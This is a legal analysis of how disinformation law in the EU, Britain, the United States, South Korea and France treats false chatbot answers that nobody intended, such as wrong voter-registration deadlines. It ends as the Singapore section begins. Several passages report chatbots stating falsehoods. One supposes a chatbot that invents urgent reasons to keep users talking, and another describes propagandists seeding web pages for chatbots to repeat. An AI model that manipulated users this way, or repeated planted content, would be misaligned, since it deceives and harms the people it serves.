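# Disinformation law and AI falsehoods that nobody intended

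## What does it mean for a falsehood to have no deceiver?

Disinformation law is a loose name for the rules that governments, courts and online platforms apply to harmful false statements. It includes election offences, platform regulation and, at its edges, defamation and consumer law. Legislators and judges wrote most of these rules with human speakers in mind, and many apply only to a speaker who meant to deceive or knew the statement was false. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can produce a convincing false statement that nobody meant to make. Such a statement is an unintended falsehood, meaning that no developer, business using the system, user or author of the underlying sources wanted it.

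Chatbots' wrong answers about voter registration in Nevada are a simple case. Since 2019, the state has let people register and vote on the same day. PBS reported that when researchers and election officials put voting questions to five chatbots in January 2024, four wrongly answered that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. A resident who believed this would have stayed home for no reason. "Scary is when one person is dissuaded from voting," Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*.

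It is hard to find anyone who wanted that answer. Anthropic's head of trust and safety told reporters that language models sometimes "hallucinate" incorrect information, according to CBS News, and the developers have since worked to prevent it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company supplies ChatGPT with registration deadlines from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) explains that Google also draws on Democracy Works for its AI answers.

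Errors of this kind have become rarer. *AI and Elections* (States United, 2026) put a short list of common questions about three states to ChatGPT and Google's AI search early in 2026 and found no factual errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put harder questions to six current models in June 2026, covering ten states chosen partly because their rules had recently changed, and every model got something wrong. In Arizona, for example, when officials cannot match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter has five calendar days after the 2026 election to confirm their identity. Five of the six models gave the period as five business days, which used to be the rule, so a voter who trusted the answer could have turned up on 10 November, two days after the deadline.

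### Disinformation and misinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive or to gain, while misinformation is such content shared without intent to deceive. The same statement can be either, depending on the intent of the person spreading it. A campaign worker who makes up a polling date to keep opponents at home spreads disinformation, but someone who believes the date and forwards it to family spreads misinformation.

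Policy writers usually trace the distinction between disinformation and misinformation to *Information Disorder*, a report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe in 2017. The report sorts cases by whether the content is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Disinformation is false content that someone knowingly shares to do harm, and misinformation is false content shared without meaning harm. (The report adds "malinformation" for genuine material, such as leaked private emails, that someone releases to hurt another person.) Later definitions, including the EU's, mostly replace the aim of harming with an aim of deceiving or gaining something, so they still depend on a person's aims. *Information Disorder* also breaks each case down into an agent, a message and an interpreter. The Nevada answer is a message and the voter who reads it is an interpreter,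 but it is much less clear who the agent is.

AI Democracy Projects (2024), the group that ran the Nevada tests, also distinguished fake images and voices, which their makers intend to mislead, from the "plausible-sounding unverified guesses" that its testers found.

### The ladder of mental elements

Lawyers call the state of mind that a rule requires the rule's mental element. The best-known grading is in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It has four grades, and below them is liability that requires no particular state of mind. Other systems draw the lines a little differently, but the order is much the same. German criminal law, for instance, treats foreseeing a result and accepting it as intent. A wrong registration deadline can illustrate most of these levels.

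1. *Purpose.* The person acts in order to bring the result about. A campaign worker prints leaflets with a false deadline so that the other side's supporters will miss the real one.
2. *Knowledge.* The person knows that the statement is false, whatever the motive. The owner of the print shop notices the wrong date, does not care who wins, and prints the leaflets because the job pays.
3. *Recklessness.* The person is aware of a serious risk that the statement is false and goes ahead. A volunteer hears that the legislature may have moved the deadline and posts the old date without looking it up.
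4. *Negligence.* The person may never notice the risk, but a reasonable person would have. A newspaper editor copies the date from the previous election's voter guide, and it does not cross her mind that it could have changed.
5. *Strict liability.* Neither intent, knowledge nor carelessness matters. In 1908 an English newspaper ran a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper maintained that the character was fictional. A real barrister of that name sued for libel and won, and in December 1909 the House of Lords upheld the award, holding that the publisher's intentions were no defence.

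The top three levels of fault all depend on someone's state of mind, but negligence mostly depends on conduct. A court compares what the person did with what a careful person would have done, which it can do as easily for a company as for an editor.

Whether a rule applies also depends on what it requires a person to know. A chatbot company knows that some of the chatbot's answers will be false, but when a Nevadan types in a question, nobody at the company knows that this particular answer will be false. A rule that requires knowledge of the particular falsehood therefore does not cover the company at that moment.

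But a publisher can learn later that a statement is false. In the summer of 2024, after President Biden left the presidential race, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, gave out false ballot deadlines for several states. Users spread the claim to other platforms, where it reached millions of people. Grok kept repeating it for ten days before the company corrected it, according to a letter from state election officials that Fortune (2024) reported. If someone at the company learned of the error on the second day, then the company knowingly published the same false answers on the third.

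### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, the developer runs the function over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. To answer a question, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product of single steps:

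$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

None of these factors measures whether a statement is true. Truth influences the output indirectly, because true sentences are common in the training text and because developers train their models further on examples and ratings of good answers. This works very well on subjects with plenty of documentation, but on thinly documented ones the most probable continuation may merely resemble a correct answer.

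The sentence "In Nevada you must register by" is normally completed with a date, and in many American states that date is some weeks before the election. A model can fluently complete the sentence with such a date because the same calculation produces both the grammar and the date. This is one plausible cause of the error. Stale web pages are another, and PBS noted that some of the chatbots did seem to draw on outdated or inaccurate sources.

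A fluent output that is false or unsupported by its sources is usually called a hallucination. The word is misleading for legal purposes because it suggests a mind that has lost its grip on reality. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, list "hallucinate" among the terms of art that computer scientists borrowed from human life but that have little to do with human mechanisms, and write that models "lack intent or feeling". Some hallucinations are entirely invented. When the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) tested chatbots on voting with a disability, every model made something up at least once, and the inventions included a law, a voting machine and a disability rights organisation.

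A model can still produce falsehoods when it is given accurate sources. Many chatbots now search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps a good deal. In the June 2026 tests, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. But the model still generates its answer one token at a time, and nothing forces the answer to match the pages. Computer scientists therefore distinguish factual errors, where the output conflicts with the world, from faithfulness errors, where it departs from the source it is meant to reflect. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) explains this distinction for readers outside the field.

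Summaries are especially prone to faithfulness errors because they have to leave things out, and the model may omit an exception to a rule. Utah's postal ballots have a field for four digits of an identity number. If a voter leaves it blank, the ballot can still be counted, since officials fall back on the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the fallback. When they asked broader questions about postal voting, nine answers mentioned the four digits, but only four of those explained the fallback. The other five described a real requirement but left readers to conclude, wrongly, that a ballot without the digits would not be counted. Citations don't guarantee accuracy either. States United refers to a study for the *New York Times* in which Google's AI summaries often cited pages that did not support what they stated.

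An answer can also be faithful to its source and still false. The Arizona deadline seems to be an example, since the old rule was correct when officials published it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes another, in which Google's AI search summary repeated an April Fools' story about microscopic bees that power computers. The story's writer meant it as a joke and presumably expected readers to get it.

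### The people behind an answer

At least four parties contribute to a chatbot's answer. Source authors write the text that the developer trains the model on or that the chatbot retrieves. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as an airline does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The user types the question and may pass the answer on. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, and there are often other firms in between. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues urge lawyers to study the industry's business models.

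Someone can intend to deceive at any of these points. The user was the deceiver in January 2024, when a political consultant used AI tools to imitate President Biden's voice in calls urging New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary. Propagandists act as source authors when they publish false pages on subjects where little reliable text exists, hoping that chatbots will draw on them. A deployer could instruct its chatbot to deny that customers have a right to a refund. A provider could train a model to favour one party's version of events.

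It may also be that nobody intended to deceive. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the citations from the six models they studied and found no sign of successful manipulation. About 60 percent of the citations on ordinary voting questions led to government sites. Officials had written accurate pages and the developers wanted accurate answers, but some of the answers were still wrong.

Some falsehoods fall between these extremes because a deliberate choice had an unintended result. In Shao's example, a developer adjusts an image model to avoid stereotypes, and the model then produces pictures that misrepresent who was actually there. The developer meant to make the adjustment but not to mislead anyone, so whether "intent" is present depends on which of the two a rule refers to.

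### Four test cases

This report uses four invented cases to compare rules from very different branches of law. In each case, nobody involved wanted the false statement or knew of it before it appeared on screen.

1. *The wrong voting deadline.* A chatbot tells a Nevada resident that registration has closed. She could still register, but she believes the answer and does not vote.
2. *The invented crime.* Someone asks a chatbot about a local councillor, and the answer describes a fraud conviction that never happened. Real tests have come close to this. When the British think tank Demos questioned five AI services before the 2026 Scottish election, the answers included a made-up expenses scandal and a made-up nepotism scandal, as Local Government Lawyer reported.
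3. *The false claim about a business's own services.* An airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline does not offer, and he buys a ticket on the strength of it. Air Canada lost a case on similar facts in 2024.
4. *The false safety advice.* A chatbot tells a user that she can safely mix two household cleaners. The mixture gives off chlorine gas and injures her lungs.

Depending on the case, the loss is a vote, a reputation, some money or a person's health. Each case can also continue after the first answer to the point where someone complains and the company learns what answers its system has been producing.

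### Is a hallucination a new kind of inaccuracy?

Shao argues that human misinformation grows out of something in the person, such as bias, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive, while a hallucination grows out of gaps in the training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on the output. Shao arranges inaccuracies on a ring according to how much control people have over them. Deepfakes and badly written prompts sit where human control is strongest, and hallucinations sit on the opposite side, because a person starts the process but does not choose the falsehood. If that is right, some familiar remedies fit hallucinations badly, since fact-checks and reminders to think about accuracy often presuppose a communicator with beliefs and aims. Shao also suggests that people may be slower to challenge a claim with no identifiable author, though nobody has yet shown this.

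One objection is that the term "misinformation" already covers these falsehoods, and Shao's own definition supports it. Shao counts as misinformation any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether it comes from ignorance, honest error or deceit, so hallucinations qualify. But Shao's article is inconsistent, since it opens by calling hallucinations a distinct form of misinformation and closes by calling them different from misinformation. Machine-made errors without a deceiver are also not limited to chatbots. Pixel Envy's *Google Is Highlighting the Wrong Voter Registration Deadline for Several States* recorded wrong dates for Texas and ten other states in Google's Featured Snippets, the boxes that show a passage from a web page at the top of the search results.

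The objection succeeds for the voter, since a wrong date does the same damage wherever it comes from. But part of Shao's argument still holds for a court. The uncle who forwards a wrong polling date has made a statement, and a judge can ask what he believed and whether he checked. Even a Featured Snippet copies words that a person wrote. But nobody had claimed that the councillor was convicted of fraud until the software generated that claim. Any inquiry into a state of mind therefore has to examine people who did not make the accusation but decided to release the model, put it on a website, or leave it running after a complaint.

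## How do EU rules define disinformation?

The European Union has no single statute on disinformation. Its definitions come from policy papers and a voluntary code for online platforms. Its binding duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates services such as social networks and search engines, and the AI Act of 2024. The definitions depend heavily on intent, but the binding duties depend on it much less, so they are more likely to cover a falsehood that nobody meant to produce.

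These rules protect people in the EU, so they don't cover the Nevada resident in the first test case. Suppose instead that she lives in Lyon and wants to vote in the French presidential election of April 2027. Until a reform took effect in 2019, French voters had to register by 31 December of the year before an election. They can now register until the sixth Friday before the vote, a date in March for this election. At the end of January she asks ChatGPT whether she still has time. It tells her that the deadline was 31 December, and she gives up.

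### From the 2018 definition to the Code of Conduct

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the policy paper *Tackling online disinformation*. It defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone creates, presents and disseminates "for economic gain or to intentionally deceive the public", and that may cause public harm. The definition excluded reporting errors, satire and parody, and clearly identified partisan news. Several platforms and advertising bodies signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation later that year.

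The Commission's European Democracy Action Plan of December 2020 redefined disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain" and that may cause public harm. The new definition dropped the word "verifiably" and added political gain. The plan separately defined misinformation as content shared "without harmful intent though the effects can be still harmful", such as false information that people pass on to friends and family in good faith.

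The words about gain make more sense if the falsehood itself has to bring in the money, as when a website invents a celebrity's death to attract clicks. If selling a product that contains falsehoods were enough, every mistake in a newspaper that sells copies would be disinformation. OpenAI also distributes some false answers for money. It sells subscriptions and has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But it gains nothing from getting a French deadline wrong, so the Lyon answer is not disinformation under either text.

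The Commission then asked platforms, in guidance issued in 2021, to look beyond intent. Disinformation in the narrow sense remained the main target, but the guidance also called for action on misinformation "when there is a significant public harm dimension", with safeguards for free speech, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The signatories included this in a strengthened Code of Practice in June 2022, which has since become the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025).

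The first clause of the Code gives "Disinformation", with a capital D, a much wider meaning than the ordinary word. The term covers misinformation, disinformation, information influence operations and foreign interference, and footnotes define each in the Action Plan's words. Disinformation with a small d requires an intention to deceive or to gain. An influence operation requires coordinated efforts to sway an audience by deceptive means, and foreign interference requires coercive and deceptive efforts by a foreign state or its agents. Only misinformation requires no bad intent, so an unintended falsehood can come under the Code only as misinformation.

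EU officials also use a newer term, foreign information manipulation and interference. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, defines it as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens political values, procedures and processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, and state or non-state actors must conduct it "in an intentional and coordinated manner". Because the definition concerns behaviour and not truth, a campaign can qualify even if every item in it is accurate. If a foreign agency planted web pages with the old French deadline in the hope that chatbots would repeat it, that would qualify, but a model's reliance on a government page from 2017 would not.

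### Does the Code cover a chatbot's mistake?

The Lyon answer probably counts as misinformation under the Code, though there are two possible objections, neither of which seems strong. The first is that the definition covers content that is "shared", and its example is of people sharing content with friends and family. But that is only an example, and content that nobody meant any harm by fits the words "without harmful intent". The second is that a footnote excludes "reporting errors", which a chatbot company might say includes a wrong date. But the footnote lists reporting errors alongside satire and partisan commentary, and the list seems meant to protect the press.

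This has limited practical effect because the definition alone imposes no obligations. Signatories choose which commitments to accept. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, counts 43 of them, including keeping advertising away from disinformation, labelling political advertisements, fighting manipulation and letting users flag harmful false information. Most of these suit a platform that carries other people's posts. The commitment on AI systems mainly refers signatories to the AI Act's rules on transparency and manipulation, neither of which requires an AI system to give a deadline correctly. The commitments on safe design and authoritative sources come closer to addressing such errors, since a search company could meet them by putting the official registration page at the top of its results.

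The Code gained some legal weight when it became a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. It is still voluntary, and signatories can leave, but the largest platforms and search engines that sign must now have an independent auditor check every year whether they keep their commitments. The February 2025 list of signatories includes Google for its search engine and Microsoft for Bing, but not OpenAI. The signatories have since published their first reports under the new status, according to the European Commission. If a large company refuses to join without explanation, Recital 104 of the DSA allows regulators to take that into account when they decide whether the company has broken the law.

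### The hosting exemption

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) does not define disinformation, although Article 3, its list of definitions, includes "illegal content". The word appears in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, where its meaning varies slightly. Recital 84 treats disinformation as one kind of "misleading or deceptive content", while recital 104 refers to bots and fake accounts that create "intentionally inaccurate or misleading information". The omission does little harm because the DSA deals with false content in two ways, neither of which depends on the term.

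The older route is the hosting exemption in Article 6, which protects companies that store other people's material. A company has to satisfy three conditions:

1. *The information came from a user.* The exemption covers only what a user of the service provided and asked the company to store.
2. *The company did not know.* It must have no actual knowledge of the illegal content. If someone claims damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
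3. *The company acted once it did know.* A company that learns of illegal content keeps its protection only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it.

The knowledge must concern particular content. Under recital 22, being aware in a general sense that its service holds some illegal material does not give a company this knowledge, but a precise and well-supported notice can. The exemption can only block liability, so if it fails, the person suing still needs another law that makes the company liable.

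Suppose the Lyon voter's brother posts a screenshot of the answer on Facebook. Meta can rely on the exemption because it is storing a post that he provided. OpenAI is in a different position because the voter gave it only a question, and its model generated the false date. Under Recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that the service provider itself supplies, and a court in Munich has already refused it in a dispute over AI-generated claims. The DSA has similar exemptions for companies that transmit information or make temporary copies of it, but only if they leave the information unmodified.

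The exemption also concerns only *illegal* content, meaning information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. A false registration date may break no law if the person who published it made an honest mistake. Even a clear complaint would then not give the company knowledge of illegal content, so Article 6 would give it no reason to correct the answer.

### The systemic-risk duties

The DSA's newer route applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to deal with harm on the scale of a whole society, and the duties apply whether or not anyone meant to cause it. They work in four steps:

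1. *Find the risks.* At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. The list in Article 34 includes "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".
2. *Weigh them.* The company considers how severe and how probable each harm is. Recital 79 suggests asking how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo it.
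3. *Reduce them.* Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The company might redesign a feature, test and adapt its algorithms, or give users more information.
4. *Submit to checks.* Independent auditors examine the company's compliance every year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The risk assessment must consider whether people manipulate the service on purpose, for instance through fake accounts, but this is only one of several factors. Recital 84 also directs companies to consider lawful information that adds to the risks, and how their own design contributes to them. A model that regularly gives out outdated election rules fits this description even if nobody has tampered with it.

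The Commission has treated hallucinations as a risk of this kind since at least March 2024, when it asked Google, Microsoft and other companies with designated services how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, and named hallucinations among them. The following month it issued election guidelines, which recommend that AI-generated information on voting rely, as far as possible, on official sources, and that companies warn users about errors. These recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignores them would have to show that it had reduced the risk another way.

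### ChatGPT as a search engine

Until 2026, the systemic-risk duties applied to chatbots only through companies that the Commission had already designated for other services. Google, for example, has to consider the AI summaries in its search engine, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this was the first designation of an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. In early December, ChatGPT still appeared to be the only chatbot designated in its own right. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according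 to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The legal basis is Article 3(j), which defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it can respond to queries "including by searching the web". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this result months earlier, saying that the definition should follow what a service does for its users, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The legal scholar Joan Barata disagreed in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He thought that only some of ChatGPT's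 features were search in the strict sense, and he wanted to separate tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers.

This disagreement matters for the Lyon voter because ChatGPT does not search the web for every question. If it searched before giving her the date, its answer clearly falls within the designated service, but the position is less clear if the model produced the date from its training alone. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that a request for the names of local candidates should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. However, Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be one.

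Their reading seems better, at least for factual questions about elections. Otherwise OpenAI would have to assess answers that draw on current web pages but could ignore those that rely on the model's training, which are probably riskier. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, most answers without a citation were incomplete. The voter in Lyon may not notice whether the model searched the web.

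Stan also argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability. The argument has some merit, because the DSA defines an online platform as a type of hosting service, so the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content. But the label alone would hardly have settled whether OpenAI was liable, because recital 29 makes the exemptions depend, case by case, on what a service technically does. A court would still have had to decide who supplied the false date. The search-engine label doesn't settle that question either, because recital 28 lists search engines among the services that can be exempt if they meet the conditions.

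### What the duties would mean for the Lyon voter

A small error rate can become a systemic risk at ChatGPT's size, although a single wrong answer is not one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of its 159 million search users in the EU ask about registering to vote before an election, and that 1 percent of those get a wrong deadline. About 16,000 people would be misinformed. The harm would also be irreversible, because any votes lost as a result could not be recovered after polling day. An assessment that left out this possibility would be hard to defend, especially since researchers have published tests showing such errors.

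OpenAI would then have to choose a remedy. It could give ChatGPT deadlines from the French authorities, much as it already uses Democracy Works in the United States, or it could send users to the official registration site. It could also test the model on rules that have recently changed. Outsiders may be able to check the results because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, designation gives approved researchers a right to request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk.

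The duty is only to take effective measures, so OpenAI could do everything that Articles 34 and 35 require and still give this voter the wrong date. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the law, but she would have to show that OpenAI had fallen short of its duties and that a better system would have given her the right answer. She would also have to persuade a court to assign a monetary value to a missed vote. The systemic-risk duties are therefore more likely to reduce the number of wrong deadlines than to help someone who has already relied on one.

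### Manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closer than the DSA to banning deception directly. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, forbids companies to market or use AI systems that rely on subliminal methods or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if a serious distortion of people's behaviour is "the objective, or the effect". The system must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

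Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator need not prove that the company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. Recital 29 adds that nobody need have intended the significant harm. The effect is clear in the Lyon case, where the voter wanted to register, read a false date and stayed at home. It is debatable whether one lost vote is "significant harm", but thousands might well be.

The word "purposefully", which describes the technique, makes the ban hard to apply here. The Lyon answer came from the same process that produces ChatGPT's correct answers, and nobody designed that process to mislead. Even if "purposefully" is read as applying only to "manipulative", so that a "deceptive" technique needs no purpose, the system must still deploy a technique, and a stray outdated date hardly seems to be one. The ban therefore probably does not apply to an ordinary hallucination.

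It could apply more easily to a system with a settled tendency to manipulate. An example would be a chatbot that came to invent urgent reasons for people not to leave because its developer had trained it to keep them talking. The developer might never have wanted the inventions, but they would recur, serve the developer's goal, and probably show up in testing. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 support this reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines state that providers should not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. That test depends on what a provider could have foreseen, which makes it much closer to negligence than to purpose.

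None of this has been tested much in practice. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under it. The guidelines are also not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

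### Why a label does not make an answer true

Article 50 of the AI Act contains transparency duties that apply regardless of intent. The Act set 2 August 2026 as their starting date, and the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on them two weeks earlier. In November 2025 it had proposed more time for systems already on the market to meet the duty to mark their output. Three of the duties bear on false information:

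- A provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- A provider must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- A deployer must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

OpenAI can comply with all of this and still give the Lyon voter the wrong date. She opened ChatGPT herself, so she already knows she is dealing with AI, and the hidden marking is meant for software. The notice and the marking both concern where a text came from and are the same for correct and false answers, so they cannot help her tell the two apart. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a little more useful, because it may prompt her to check. But she asked a chatbot so that she would not have to look up the rule, and she cannot tell from a general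 warning that this is the answer to check.

The disclosure duty for published AI-written text also does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If a local news site in Lyon has AI write a voting guide, an editor who remembers the old rule could approve the guide's 31 December deadline, and the site could then lawfully publish the false date without a label.

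## Which national laws on false information require intent or knowledge?

EU law mostly leaves the punishment of false statements to national legislators. National laws inside and outside the EU cover almost the full range of requirements for intent or knowledge. In criminal cases, a prosecutor must usually prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and also wanted it to cause some harm. Some civil and administrative rules require much less.

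The example of the wrong registration deadline doesn't work for Singapore and South Korea, which put citizens on the electoral roll automatically. For these two countries, the example can instead be a chatbot that tells a voter the polls close later than they do, so she arrives after they have closed.

### Offences that require a harmful aim

Section 179 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* created a false communications offence for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Solicitors Journal's *Online disinformation and the law* calls it the most bespoke British offence against online disinformation. The prosecution has to establish three things about a message:

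1. *Knowledge.* It conveys information that the sender "knows to be false".
2. *Intended harm.* When sending it, the sender meant to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it.
3. *No excuse.* The sender had no reasonable excuse.

The law firm Kingsley Napley points out that a company can commit the offence. But the wrong deadline does not meet the first requirement, because nobody at the company knows that this answer is false. It would probably not meet the second either, because losing a vote is not a physical injury and would rarely be a psychological one. For the same reason, section 179 might not cover a campaign worker who deliberately prints a false date. Election law does cover him, because the Elections Act 2022 widened the offence of undue influence to include acts designed to deceive someone about the administration of an election, but that offence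 also depends on his purpose.

According to Antoniou (2024), in *New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023*, section 179 targets internet trolls, among others. Prosecutors have used it sparingly. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites official figures showing 23 prosecutions for false communications, compared with hundreds for threatening ones.

Several American states have specific offences for false voting information. Minnesota's 2023 law makes it an offence, in the 60 days before an election, to transmit information that one "knows to be materially false" with the intent of using it to keep someone from voting. Virginia's similar offence protects only registered voters and covers only a few subjects, such as the date of the election and the location of the polling place. Nevada, the setting of the first test case, forbids using a "fraudulent contrivance"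 to prevent a person from voting. A contrivance is something a person devises, so the term does not seem to fit the chatbot's date, which nobody devised.

Such laws can be hard to enforce even against a deliberate deception. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted a consultant of voter suppression, although he admitted arranging the fake Biden calls. He said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it, so it is unclear how much his motive mattered to the jury.

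South Korea has the newest of these laws, an amendment to its Network Act that the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and that took effect on 7 July 2026. According to *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025), by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the amendment bans distributing false or manipulated information online if the distributor knows it is false or manipulated, intends "to harm others or obtain unjust profits", and infringes someone's rights or the public interest. The ban does not apply to the chatbot's wrong closing time, because nobody at the company knows of the error and, as under the EU definition, selling subscriptions is not the same as profiting from a falsehood.

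News organisations and influencers who break the ban can owe up to five times the victim's actual loss. According to Shin & Kim's *Cabinet Approves Enforcement Decree Amendment to the Network Act to Curb Misinformation* (2026), these enhanced damages apply only if the poster published at least three other items in the previous three months, earned revenue from posting, and had either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month. The regulator also promised some protection for honest mistakes. Jung's *Q&A Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* (2026) reports that an outlet does not owe enhanced damages for a public-interest story that it believed on reasonable grounds.

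The amendment also contains a much less demanding rule. Anyone who negligently causes damage by distributing false information online can owe ordinary compensation, and the victim does not have to prove knowledge or a harmful aim. If the loss is clear but hard to quantify, as a lost vote would be, the court may award up to 50 million won (about $33,000). This could help someone who has lost a vote, but she would still have to show that the company was careless, and a court might not regard a private answer to one person as "distribution".

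The amendment's platform duties are less likely to help her. They require large services to handle reports of false information and publish their policies. But according to BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026), they cover services through which users exchange information with each other, and the government excluded search services. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, which brought it under the EU's systemic-risk duties, would therefore exempt it from South Korea's platform duties.

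Journalists' groups consider the Korean law vague and fear that it will discourage critical reporting (Kim, 2026, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*). In July the Constitutional Court dismissed a lawyer's challenge at the preliminary stage without considering its merits (Hong, 2026, *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*). An opposition lawmaker, Joo Jin-woo, announced a group challenge on 18 November (Bae, 2026, *주진우 의원, '입틀막' 정보통신망법 집단 헌법소송 제기*).

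### Bad faith and deliberate spreading in France

Article 27 of France's press law of 1881 punishes anyone who publishes, spreads or reproduces false news "in bad faith" if it disturbs the public peace or could do so. The maximum fine is normally €45,000. Bad faith here means knowing that the news is false, so the article does not cover the answer the voter in Lyon received. An outdated registration date also hardly counts as news and is unlikely to disturb the public peace.

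Article L. 97 of the French electoral code is a closer match. It provides for up to a year in prison for people who lead voters to abstain by means of false news, slanderous rumours "or other fraudulent manoeuvres". The voter in Lyon did abstain because of something false, but the word "other" implies that the false news must itself be a fraudulent manoeuvre, which an honest error is not.

In December 2018 France added a faster procedure for elections. Starting three months before the month of a national vote, a prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge to stop the spread of inaccurate or misleading claims that could distort the result. The judge has 48 hours to decide and can order hosting companies or, failing them, internet access providers to act. For the presidential election of April 2027 the period begins on 1 January, so it would include the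 Lyon answer.

The Constitutional Council upheld the law but read it narrowly. The claim must be obviously inaccurate or misleading, and the risk to the vote must be obvious. The spreading must also be massive, artificial or automated, and deliberate. The registration date is plainly wrong, and ChatGPT's answers are automated. If thousands of people received the same date, a judge might accept that the spreading was massive, even though each saw it in a private conversation. But OpenAI did not spread the date deliberately, so the request would fail.

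The first request under the law failed for different reasons. In 2019 two politicians asked a Paris court to have Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister described demonstrators' entry into a hospital as an attack. The court found the post exaggerated but not wholly detached from the facts, and saw no evidence that anyone had spread it by artificial or automated means.

### Three standards in one Singapore law

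Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2019), usually called POFMA, treats the same false statement in three ways.

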